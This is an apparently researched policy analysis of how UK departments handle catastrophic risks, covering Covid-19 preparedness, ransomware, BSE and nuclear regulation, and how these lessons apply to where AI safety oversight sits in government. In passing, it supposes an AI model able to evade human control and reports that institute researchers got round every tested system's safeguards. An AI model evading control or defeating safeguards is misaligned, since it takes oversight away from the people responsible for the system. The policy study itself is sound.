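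Two of these placements depend on how strictly one defines responsibility. Sainsbury answered questions about asteroids in Parliament in June 1999, before he set up the Task Force. If that made his department responsible, the Task Force moves to the top row and the table has no exception to the first claim. The same department commissioned the nanotechnology study. If commissioning it counts as accepting responsibility, the missing research becomes a second example of a responsible department failing to act. It would be a stronger example than the telescope, because the government had promised the research and didn't deliver it.

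Four cases are also far too few to calculate a success rate, and they are not a random sample. Ministers commissioned the studies of asteroids and nanotechnology, so they were already interested, and they agreed in advance to the review that exposed the lack of research on nanoparticles. The sample leaves out warnings that ministers neither asked for nor took up, so the bottom right-hand box probably has fewer cases than it should.

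## Pandemics and ransomware: what happened when a department was responsible

In 2019 the Department of Health and Social Care was the lead government department for pandemics. It had a published strategy and several committees of scientists to advise it. Since 2005, national risk assessments had ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk. Britain was still not ready for Covid-19, which suggests that making a department responsible is not enough to ensure action on a warning.

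Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. Her first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), covers the years before the pandemic began. She concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the pandemic, although many people at home and abroad had thought it was well prepared.

### The 2011 influenza strategy

Long before 2020, experts had described what Britain would need in a pandemic. After SARS, a deadly coronavirus, spread through several countries in 2002 and 2003, Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, warned that it could return. He wanted laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds in place beforehand, instead of quick fixes for each new disease. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency, then the public body for infectious disease, reported that contact tracing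 and quarantine had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine or a rapid test.

The health department prepared mainly for influenza. In its 2011 strategy, it assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die if no treatment worked. For a population of 67 million, that means 837,500 deaths. The planners thought they almost certainly could not contain the virus, so they aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. They did not consider suppression, which means cutting infections enough to shrink the outbreak.

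A separate NHS programme for rare and very dangerous infections did include isolation and contact tracing, but only for small numbers of patients. Its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Officials had one plan for a huge influenza outbreak and another for a handful of cases of a more dangerous disease, but none for something in between, such as Covid-19.

Nobody revised the strategy after 2011. Officials recorded in November 2018 that it needed a "refresh", and did so again a year later. Ministers abandoned the strategy soon after Covid-19 arrived. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary at the time and had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months, told the Inquiry it was "woefully inadequate".

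### Exercise Cygnus and what was left undone

The department also had warnings from its own rehearsals. In February 2016 officials and health workers practised for an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in England. They proposed 12 actions, including writing a paper on how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine with those of voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign these actions to people but never did. Its most senior official told the Inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them. They did not finish the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine.

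In October 2016, Exercise Cygnus simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic in Britain. More than 950 people took part over three days, from 13 government departments, the NHS, the devolved nations, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. In the scenario, the pandemic would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic.

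Ministers responded in February 2017, when Theresa May, then prime minister, told the National Security Council's subcommittee on threats and hazards that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk facing the country. The ministers wanted officials to consider more radical ways to control transmission, such as encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, and the subcommittee never met again.

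It had asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the health department and the Cabinet Office chaired jointly. The board planned work on social care, staff absence, excess deaths and a draft emergency law, but left out the radical measures that ministers had raised. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the national security adviser that the health department had not committed enough resources. From November 2018 the board did not meet for a year, while officials prepared for a no-deal Brexit. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

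Hancock told the Inquiry that learning of Cygnus and the board had reassured him, because there was a "resourced structure" to deal with the problem. He had less reason to ask questions because a body was already nominally responsible. A minister could not have been reassured in this way if no one had been responsible for the danger.

The department did, however, deal well with Ebola between 2013 and 2016. Officials screened travellers and traced contacts, and Britain had three cases and no onward spread. The board finished its draft law and some of its work on excess deaths. The former ministers Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove argued that the no-deal preparations had helped too, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Two of the Inquiry's expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect full readiness for an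 unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19.

But the department had more than three years after Cygnus to act on its lessons, and some of them, such as expanding social care, did not depend on knowing which virus would come. This is strong evidence that making a department responsible is not enough, but it doesn't show that Britain would have done better without one. If no department had been responsible, there would probably have been no strategy and no exercise.

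### The case for putting the Cabinet Office in charge

Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead department model for "whole-system" emergencies, which involve every level of government and the whole of society. It wanted the Cabinet Office to lead the preparations instead, monitor other departments' readiness, help them fix problems and take unresolved ones to a committee of senior ministers.

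Her main argument was that the health department could not overrule the other departments whose help it needed. If it wanted health checks at the border, it would have to persuade the Home Office, which runs the border. If it wanted economic support for people told to stay at home, it would need the Treasury to agree. Sir Oliver Letwin, who had overseen resilience as a Cabinet Office minister, said that no single department could own risks of this kind, and Hallett agreed. Gove told the Inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health department early in the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

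The government's Crisis Capabilities Review had privately reached a similar view in February 2022. It found that the lead department approach could stall in new kinds of crisis that did not fit one department. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. An AI system that disrupted several sectors at once could easily cause both problems.

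However, the Cabinet Office was involved in many of the failures Hallett described. It co-chaired the board that stopped meeting. In January 2019 its emergency planning unit paused everything except a few essential activities and preparations for a no-deal exit. The centre of government deals with whatever crisis is most urgent, so it may be worse than a department at protecting slow work from interruption. Hallett's answer was to add other safeguards, including a committee chaired by the prime minister or a deputy, an independent statutory body and a report to Parliament at least every three years. She said the government had to carry out all ten of her recommendations together.

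### What the government accepted

Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reported that in January 2025 ministers "broadly" agreed with the recommendations but kept the lead department model. They said the Cabinet Office would have a larger role alongside the lead department. In a parliamentary exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government explained that the body with day-to-day responsibility best understands a danger and has the best means of acting on it.

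In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" and gave the reply on lead departments as an example. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, answered on 4 April that a review of resilience would explain how the government had strengthened the Cabinet Office's role and would bring in more independent scrutiny (McFadden, 2025).

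By July, the UK government had announced that the Cabinet Office now led on every whole-system risk jointly with the relevant department. Together they had written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out roughly when the Cabinet Office should take over the response. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work on restoring electricity while the Cabinet Office coordinated everyone else. The Cabinet Office and the relevant departments also co-chaired boards on several catastrophic risks, and these boards could refer problems to a new ministerial committee on resilience.

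This met part of Hallett's request. She had wanted the prime minister or a deputy to chair the committee, but the government gave the job to the chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. It nevertheless marked that recommendation as closed, along with the one on reports to Parliament. The other eight remained open in the July update. The health department also aimed to publish a new pandemic strategy that autumn, after a national exercise called Pegasus.

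Ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026) that they had already made significant changes to how government responds to crises. But in July the Cabinet Office had still not published its overdue guidance for lead departments. The plans for catastrophic risks are internal, so outsiders cannot judge them. The health department also had plans, and many people did not find out how poor they were until 2020.

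These reforms may not help much with AI, because the Cabinet Office's new role depends on a department being responsible for the risk, and AI still has no lead department. A secret plan for an AI emergency might exist, but the July 2025 update did not mention one.

### Ransomware and the Home Office

Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays them. Many gangs also steal the data and threaten to publish it. The Home Office leads on ransomware as a national security risk, and it has advantages that the health department lacked before Covid-19. It answers for the police and the National Crime Agency (NCA), and regularly takes criminal law through Parliament.

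In *A hostage to fortune* (December 2023), the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, concluded after an inquiry of more than a year that the Home Office was neglecting ransomware. Suella Braverman, home secretary until a month before the report, had shown "no interest" in the subject, according to UK Parliament's *How big a threat is ransomware to the UK's national security?*. The committee thought that illegal migration and small boats had taken priority.

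The committee stated this more strongly than its evidence supported. Industrial Cyber's *UK government at high risk of catastrophic ransomware attack* quotes the committee attributing the point about priorities to "some observers". The Record reported that the committee also found the Home Office had published almost nothing on cyber security and ransomware. That shows what the department wanted to talk about, but not necessarily how much it did, because much of the work against criminal gangs is secret.

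The committee found that the NCA lacked the resources to match the threat, and asked the government to pay for more aggressive operations against the gangs, according to Police Professional's *UK unprepared for large-scale ransomware attack, report warns*. The NCA still led an international operation in February 2024 that seized the website and servers of LockBit, one of the most active gangs. An operation like that takes months to prepare, so work on it must have begun while the committee was still criticising the Home Office's lack of effort.

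The committee wanted the Cabinet Office to take over responsibility for ransomware, working with the NCA and the National Cyber Security Centre, and the deputy prime minister to be directly in charge. In March 2024 the government refused, and the Home Office kept the lead. The government argued that its existing regulations and cyber strategy were sufficient, The Record reported. The committee's chair, Dame Margaret Beckett, accused ministers of an "ostrich strategy", according to Computer Weekly.

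It is doubtful whether the move would have helped. The Cabinet Office was then responsible for the government's own cyber security, and the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) found serious weaknesses in it. Departments were using at least 228 outdated computer systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were. In several departments, more than half the cyber security team posts had been vacant. In RUSI's *Critical UK infrastructure a ‘hostage of fortune’ to ransomware* (2023), Jamie MacColl, a researcher who contributed extensively to the committee's inquiry, pointed out that other governments had also struggled to make ransomware less profitable for Russian gangs.

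Then the Home Office became much more active, although responsibility for ransomware had not changed. In January 2025 it proposed banning ransom payments by public bodies and by the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. Central government departments were already banned from paying. Other victims would have to tell the authorities before paying, and the authorities could block an illegal payment, such as one to a gang under sanctions. The Home Office also proposed a duty to report attacks. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to its consultation backed the ban, and in July 2025 it said it would go ahead with the plans.

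If hospitals and councils can't pay ransoms, criminals have less reason to attack them, although a hospital that has lost its records may suffer badly before the gangs learn that it can't pay. By July 2025 the Home Office had reached a decision on the proposals, but it still needed a new law to carry it out.

The same department gave the subject little public attention under one home secretary and proposed a major change in the law under another, which suggests that the minister matters more than the department's title. But events may also have prompted the proposal. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, led to thousands of postponed appointments and operations. Or officials may have been working on the idea for some time and needed only a minister willing to put it forward. The press had reported in May 2024, after James Cleverly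 had replaced Braverman but before Labour won the election, that the Home Office was preparing proposals on reporting attacks and controlling payments.

### Biological security before and after Covid-19

Biological security covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks with germs. In July 2018 the government published its first strategy to cover all these dangers, for animals and plants as well as people. Several departments shared the work. In December 2020 the joint committee that later investigated ransomware criticised the lack of overall leadership on biological security. In 2023 its members said the government had not prepared adequately for a pandemic despite knowing that one was becoming more likely (Computer Weekly).

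A new strategy in June 2023 promised a dedicated minister who would report regularly to Parliament. The deputy national security adviser and the chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, became responsible for carrying it out. Comparing the periods before and after this change is useful because the leadership changed while the subject stayed the same.

| | Before Covid-19 | By mid-2025 |
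|---|---|---|
| Ministerial leadership | Several departments shared the strategy; the ministerial subcommittee on hazards last met in February 2017 | A dedicated minister, promised in 2023, and a ministerial committee on resilience |
| Watching for outbreaks | A small unit, set up in 2016, scanned for viruses that might reach Britain | A "Biothreats Radar" shared reports of outbreaks across government |
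| Planning for pandemics | A board for influenza only | A board for a broad range of pandemics, set up in 2021 |
| Permanent staff | Public Health England, which was prepared for small outbreaks | The UK Health Security Agency, set up in 2021 |

The minister can take only limited credit. Boris Johnson's government created the agency and the wider pandemic board two years before the 2023 strategy, so the new post cannot have led to either. Covid-19 had killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, so any government would have come under pressure to act.

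The minister probably deserves more credit for the Biothreats Radar, which the government promised in 2023 and had launched by June 2025, despite a general election and a change of governing party in between. In July 2025 the new government published a report on its progress with the strategy it had inherited. Governments often drop their predecessors' plans, so this is some evidence that clear leadership helps work to survive. But memories of the pandemic were still fresh, and a fairer test would be whether such work continues ten or fifteen years after it.

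Hallett welcomed the lead minister but noted that the 2023 strategy had no deadlines for measuring progress. Without deadlines, a minister who reports regularly to Parliament can always say that the work is continuing.

### What a responsible department needs in order to act

A department can do little about a large danger if it cannot get other departments to act. Health checks at ports involved Public Health England, Border Force, local councils and the NHS, and before 2017 no document explained how they should work together. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities for ports. None of it was finished when Covid-19 arrived. Dame Jenny Harries, who later ran the UK Health Security Agency, called border controls one of the "wicked issues" that Public Health England could not resolve without help from almost everyone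 in government.

The Treasury did not help with planning either. George Osborne, chancellor until July 2016, told the Inquiry that his department planned only for the financial and economic emergencies it led on. It had no list of measures for supporting people during a pandemic, so ministers had to devise them in 2020. The Lords committee on risk planning had found the same weakness in 2021.

A department's powers are of little use if its staff are repeatedly moved to other work. In 2016 the health department reviewed its workload and suspended its study of quarantine in East Asia, which was still on hold in 2020. The no-deal preparations were an extreme case, but a senior Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 for which his colleagues had put other work aside. Each of those decisions may have been reasonable, but the work they postponed was usually preparation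 for something that might never happen. A budget that officials could not use for the latest crisis would protect this preparation better than a general instruction to give it priority.

A senior minister's interest can bring both money and influence. David Cameron told the Inquiry that only a prime minister can put the full weight of government behind a decision. He put Letwin in charge of the subcommittee on hazards and thought it important that its minister had influence with him. Both men left office in July 2016, three months before Cygnus, and the subcommittee met only once more, to consider the results of Cygnus. Work on a danger is therefore at risk at every reshuffle if it depends on one powerful minister.

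An interested minister may carry out a bad plan more energetically instead of correcting it. The 2011 strategy went unrevised throughout Letwin's time in charge, despite his attention. He later said that he could not have overruled the scientists, but should have considered whether they had "asked the right questions".

The people best placed to point out the flaw were often not asked to. The health department set the agenda for its advisers on respiratory viruses. One of them, Professor Wendy Barclay, said the work it set left no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. Sir Andrew Pollard, who chaired the committee on vaccines, could not recall the department asking it to plan for any pandemic other than influenza, although its members had the expertise. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of the respiratory virus group, defended the narrow approach and said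 a government advisory committee should answer the questions put to it.

Outside bodies could not make up for this, because the department shared so little. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. It did not learn of the MERS exercise until 2022. Its chief executive said knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed how councils planned.

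Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, suggested that advisers spend about 80% of their time on what the government asks and 20% on what it has not asked. Hallett agreed, and also wanted officials to use "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for faults in a plan before an emergency. For a danger as uncertain as loss of control of AI, the unrequested 20% may matter most, because the department's first description of the problem could easily be wrong.

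## Whether the department that promotes a technology can also guard against it

When a department promotes AI, MPs and journalists judge its minister largely on growth and investment, such as how many data centres companies build in Britain. A warning that the industry's products are dangerous threatens those results. The health department, by contrast, was not promoting an industry that stood to lose if Britain took pandemics more seriously.

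Suppose officials tell the minister that a new kind of AI agent has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in the next ten years. If the minister restricts it, companies will complain that week and may invest elsewhere. If the minister does nothing, a disaster probably won't happen, and if it does, someone else will probably be minister by then. Even an honest minister may therefore question the warning more closely than the investment.

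Critics who call such a department biased may mean that it knowingly puts the industry ahead of the public, or only that it too readily believes the convenient account of a risk. This difference mattered a great deal in the inquiry into mad cow disease.

### Mad cow disease and the agriculture ministry

In November 1986 government vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). It spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) took charge. It supported farmers and food companies, but it also shared responsibility for food safety with the health department. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused variant CJD, a fatal disease in people.

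MAFF officials knew from the beginning how easily Britain could lose its beef industry, according to a commentary in Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*. Its writer asked how culpable they would have been if they had caused a collapse in beef sales and BSE had then proved as harmless to people as scrapie, a similar disease of sheep.

The ministry banned the feed in July 1988 and removed cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food in November 1989. But in the first half of 1987 officials had restricted what they told other vets about the disease, partly because they were worried about exports. They did not ask the chief medical officer about the danger to people until March 1988, about 16 months after the discovery.

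Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the public inquiry into BSE. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (October 2000) rejected the accusation that MAFF had a deliberate policy of putting farmers' interests ahead of consumers'. The inquiry also found that the government had not lied to the public, and that its measures were sensible, though sometimes late and badly enforced.

They put some of the blame on the mistaken belief, held by many of the people involved before 1996, that BSE did not threaten human life. This belief made those people less rigorous about the measures that protected human life. The government was so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction that it did not tell the public, or the people enforcing the precautions, that humans might be at risk.

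This looks like the milder kind of bias, but the BSE Inquiry did not attribute the belief to MAFF's duty to farmers in its key conclusions. The belief also had a more innocent source, the advice that independent scientists under Sir Richard Southwood gave ministers in February 1989. They said that the risk to people was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. A ministry with no farmers to support would have received the same advice, though it might have paid more attention to the warning.

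### Why food safety went to a separate agency

The government moved food safety from MAFF to the new Food Standards Agency in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported, so his findings about bias cannot have been the reason. Tony Blair had asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design an agency before winning the 1997 election, after years of food scares had damaged public trust.

Erik Millstone, a researcher at Sussex University, told a conference about the agency that September that MAFF should never have had the job of both sponsoring the food industry and regulating it (Champness, 1997, *MAFFs role "fatally flawed"*). He also accused the ministry of almost single-handedly destroying the egg and beef industries. If he was right, combining the two roles had also failed the producers MAFF was supposed to support.

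If the ministry that says beef is safe also wants people to buy it, shoppers have a reason to distrust the ministry even when it is right and nobody there is biased. Parliament therefore gave the new Food Standards Agency the main aim of protecting public health and consumers, and the power to publish its own advice. No minister runs the agency, but health ministers answer for it in Parliament.

### Nuclear power

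Britain began to separate promotion from safety much earlier in nuclear power. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, created in 1954 to develop the technology, at first judged the safety of its own reactors. In October 1957 a reactor making plutonium for weapons at Windscale caught fire and released radioactive material. Parliament passed a nuclear licensing law in 1959, and a new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate was working before the first commercial nuclear power stations opened in 1962.

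The separation was only partial. The inspectors belonged to the Ministry of Power, which wanted the power stations built, until the inspectors moved to the new Health and Safety Executive in 1975. The authority's own sites did not need licences until 1990. A fully separate statutory regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, dates from 2014.

Other countries took longer to start separating promotion from regulation. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. Japan joined an international convention that required an effective separation of the two jobs, but kept its nuclear safety agency inside the industry ministry until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Investigators for Japan's parliament blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant.

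Separation does not guarantee safety. The worst accident at an American nuclear power station, at Three Mile Island, happened in 1979, four years after the new regulator began work. In their early years, Britain's nuclear inspectors worked inside a department with an interest in the industry, as the AI Security Institute does. But nobody could run a commercial reactor without a licence, whereas an AI company can still release a model even if the institute objects.

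### What ministers wanted from the AI companies

DSIT, the technology department until July 2026, wanted investment, research and help with public services from the companies whose models its institute tested. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, mainly about using AI in public services. A memorandum with OpenAI in July covered public services and possible investment in data centres, and one with Google DeepMind in December included a laboratory for automated science. These agreements were voluntary and also provided for work with the institute on safety. In September 2025 American technology companies promised about £31 billion of investment in Britain, alongside a technology deal between the British and American governments.

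DSIT was also becoming an investor and a customer. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that its new Sovereign AI Unit would use money and computing power to keep promising AI companies in Britain. The government had separately promised to buy new chips from British start-ups if the chips worked. Narayan called the balance between home-grown and foreign technology the most important question he thought about for the country's future in AI. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), lists him as "Minister for AI Opportunities".

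All this shows that DSIT had a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict changed anything, such as by leading officials to soften a test result or drop a rule at a company's request. At the same hearing, Lord Rook asked Narayan about rumours that the government's eagerness for a US deal was reducing its cooperation with other countries. Narayan replied that he had just met ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway.

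DSIT did, however, restrain AI companies in some cases. It sought powers to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act after ministers met bereaved families. It also supported criminal liability for developers whose models can produce child sexual abuse material. In his October 2026 speech, Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to have stood up to "the richest man in the world". So a department that promotes AI can act against the industry when there are identifiable victims and the public is angry, but loss of control of an AI system, which might never happen, is a much harder test.

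### The AI bill

The strongest evidence that commercial interests affected a decision comes from the delay to Labour's promised law for developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour figures, that ministers had put the law off, partly to align with the new Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, so that ministers could write a larger bill that also dealt with copyright.

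The bill had still not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government had also rejected proposals for a "kill switch" to turn off an AI model in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control, but the government did not back it.

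At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan gave a new reason for not legislating. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

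This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who copies protected material without permission may have to pay its owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime. In the closest British test, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The government was also trying to remove both of Narayan's obstacles. It had set up AI Growth Zones to get data centres built, and in December 2024 had proposed a copyright exception that would have made training easier. The obstacles also don't protect the British public from a dangerous model built in California.

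Ministers gave different reasons in 2025 and 2026, but the result was the same. It is reasonable to suspect that a wish to keep the companies happy lay behind all of them. Conservative ministers had also declined to legislate in their white paper of March 2023. They said that rigid new legal requirements could hold back innovation, which is also a commercial reason, and could make it harder to respond quickly to advances in the technology. The second reason has some force, because technology that changes every few months is hard to legislate for. Apart from what the Guardian's unnamed sources said, the claim that investment decided the matter rests on inference.

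### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, on the day he announced the agreement with Anthropic. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Critics suspected another motive, that Kyle wanted to please Washington. Three days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The timing makes this motive plausible, but there is no published evidence that he chose the name for that reason.

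A year later Narayan gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights much the same explanation as Kyle, though he warned that it was second-hand because the name changed before his time. He thought the new name had probably helped with recruitment too, and noted that the institute's new leaders had national security experience. The institute kept studying loss of control after the change. The clearest loss was its work on bias, which matters to people rejected for jobs by an algorithm but has little to do with catastrophe.

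### Whether the July 2026 move removed the conflict

When Andy Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, he separated it from the department that supports technology companies. Jonathan Reynolds's department, BIST, took over science and innovation, but he has no authority over the institute's staff. If the institute's researchers find a dangerous fault in a company's model, they no longer report to the secretary of state who most wants that company to invest.

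But the Cabinet Office has its own reasons to want AI to succeed. It leads the effort to get the civil service to use AI, which the government called urgent, and the AI Taskforce at the centre of government is supposed to pursue growth, prosperity and changes to public services. A serious warning about a widely used model could delay that work and embarrass the people in charge of it. The Cabinet committee on AI that Burnham announced in November also has two purposes. 10 Downing Street said it would "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely".

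Narayan has the same conflict himself, since he is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. The two departments jointly issued his October speech on AI safety, in which he said the country was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". In February he had told the human rights committee that people should not think of AI as "some radically new magical thing". His tone more likely changed because AI agents had hacked several organisations in the meantime than because he had changed departments.

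The move therefore reduced the conflict for the institute but did not remove it from the government. Nobody could remove it completely, because someone has to decide how much growth to give up for safety, and the prime minister and Cabinet are the obvious people to do it. A separate safety body can only make sure that they hear the case for caution from people who aren't also responsible for promoting the technology.

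### The case for keeping the two together

Some people think it is a mistake to separate promotion from safety. They argue that the department that works with an industry understands it best, and that companies share more with officials who want them to succeed. The institute's access to unreleased models seems to support this view. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, pointed out that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos while access to it was still restricted.

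This argument weakened when the Trump administration blocked testing by foreign bodies, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. Friendly relations with the companies were not enough to preserve the institute's access, and British ministers had to help restore it. Friendly relations may still help with things that no law can easily require, such as an engineer phoning the institute about a strange result before anyone has written a report.

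Narayan also rejects the idea that safety and growth are opposed. He told the human rights committee that he was more interested in where they overlap, since people will not use AI they don't trust. The government made a similar case before the October 2026 budget, in which it gave the institute another £120 million. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports the government as saying that Britain would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand the threats. That argument probably holds for cyber attacks, which already cost businesses money, but it is less convincing when the only way to reduce a risk is to delay a profitable product.

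A department responsible only for safety might have nothing to offer the Treasury or other departments, and they might ignore it. The Food Standards Agency is a mild example. In 2010 a new government moved the agency's work on nutrition in England to the health department and some of its work on labelling to Defra, MAFF's successor. The AI institute has been well funded by comparison. Mint put its annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American equivalent at $10 million. But the American body is part of the Department of Commerce, which also promotes industry, so being in such a department doesn't guarantee money either.

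The most persuasive defence is that a protected team can be candid wherever it sits. The institute was still part of DSIT when it published an unwelcome result in its December 2025 report. Researchers had got round the safeguards of every AI system they tested, as Dame Chi Onwurah reminded Narayan. In November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister directly, in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

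However, the institute's protection is a matter of custom, and Burnham could have kept its letter private. Staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and Mint reported that they discuss their worries in private. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. Narayan compared the government's task to that of the factory inspectors of 1833, whose expertise made laws on child labour effective. Those inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's permission and reported to the home secretary, not to the Board of Trade.

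### Evidence that would settle it

The institute's two warnings had different results. When asked about the December 2025 report, Narayan praised the institute's talent, and no public decision appears to have followed. After the November 2026 letter, Burnham announced the Cabinet committee, called for an international agreement and asked companies to be more open. The institute had moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office between the two warnings, so the difference seems to favour separating the promotion of AI from the work of guarding against its risks.

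But the second warning also came just after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham had been talking to the heads of AI companies as well as to the institute. His response put little burden on the industry. He imposed no new legal duty on developers, and the extra money for testing was already in the budget.

A better test would be a case in which acting on the institute's findings would set back the government's plans for AI. Suppose the government was a month from installing a model in job centres, and the developer was planning a large British data centre, when the institute's researchers found that the model could evade human control. If ministers suspended the contract and publicly asked the company to hold back the model, that would be good evidence that one department can both promote AI and guard against its risks. If they went ahead and kept the finding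 secret, Millstone's argument about MAFF would apply to AI too. One case would not be enough, because the outcome could depend on how brave or timid the minister was.

The official papers on the AI bill might settle part of the question sooner. If officials advised that a bill was ready and ministers postponed it to protect investment, the papers would be direct evidence of the industry's influence. If officials advised that nobody could yet define which models to cover, the delay would look much more reasonable. Letters between ministers would show which departments objected. In September 2026, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that he had not written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He had published an article in the Times instead.

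## What reorganising costs, and how the 2026 arrangement has worked

Moving AI risk to a more suitable department is only worthwhile if the gain exceeds the cost. The business magazine Raconteur reports that the Institute for Government estimates the initial cost of each new department at £15 million or more, and the cost of lost productivity at far more. Dunlop, drawing on the institute's 2019 study by Durrant and Tetlow, wrote that a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in total.

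Of these costs, new computer systems are much easier to measure than pay, because suppliers invoice for them. Departments pay different salaries for the same grade, so a merged team may contain two people paid differently for the same job. Raising the lower salary adds to the pay bill every year afterwards.

Estimates of lost productivity rest largely on assumptions and are hard to check, because departments don't record how many hours their staff lose to a reorganisation. Suppose 2,000 officials each cost £70,000 a year and lose a tenth of their working time for six months. The loss would be £7 million, or £14 million if they lost a fifth of their time.

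A total for the government's own spending also leaves out the effect on businesses and research institutions that have to wait while departments sort out who does what, and any gain if the new arrangement works better.

The £15 million figure doesn't apply directly to the July 2026 reorganisation. Burnham moved most of DSIT's teams into existing departments, which should cost less than creating a new one, but he also split one workforce among three employers, which could add to the cost. For scale, £15 million is nearly a quarter of the AI Security Institute's annual budget.

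DSIT had problems of this kind for much of its life. According to Dunlop, when it took over digital government in July 2024 it struggled to recruit senior staff and had a lot of reorganising to do. Starmer added government cyber security a year later and overall policy on space weather six months after that. Dunlop complains that Burnham broke up the department just after it had done the hard work of establishing itself, so officials had to start again.

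But a new department can apparently move fast on a subject the prime minister cares about. Ministers announced the AI taskforce about five weeks after Sunak created DSIT, and hosted the Bletchley summit within nine months. The disruption probably falls on the department's less prominent work, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

### Reactions to the end of DSIT

The government defended the change mainly as a way to help the economy. Reynolds said it brought technology closer to industrial policy, Raconteur reported. A government spokesperson said DSIT's functions had gone "to where they can have the most direct impact", according to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026).

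Peers soon objected, and by 22 July they had used an urgent question in the Lords to press the new government to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Matt Clifford, who had helped to prepare the Bletchley summit, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Ian Hogarth, now chair of the AI Security Institute, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations.

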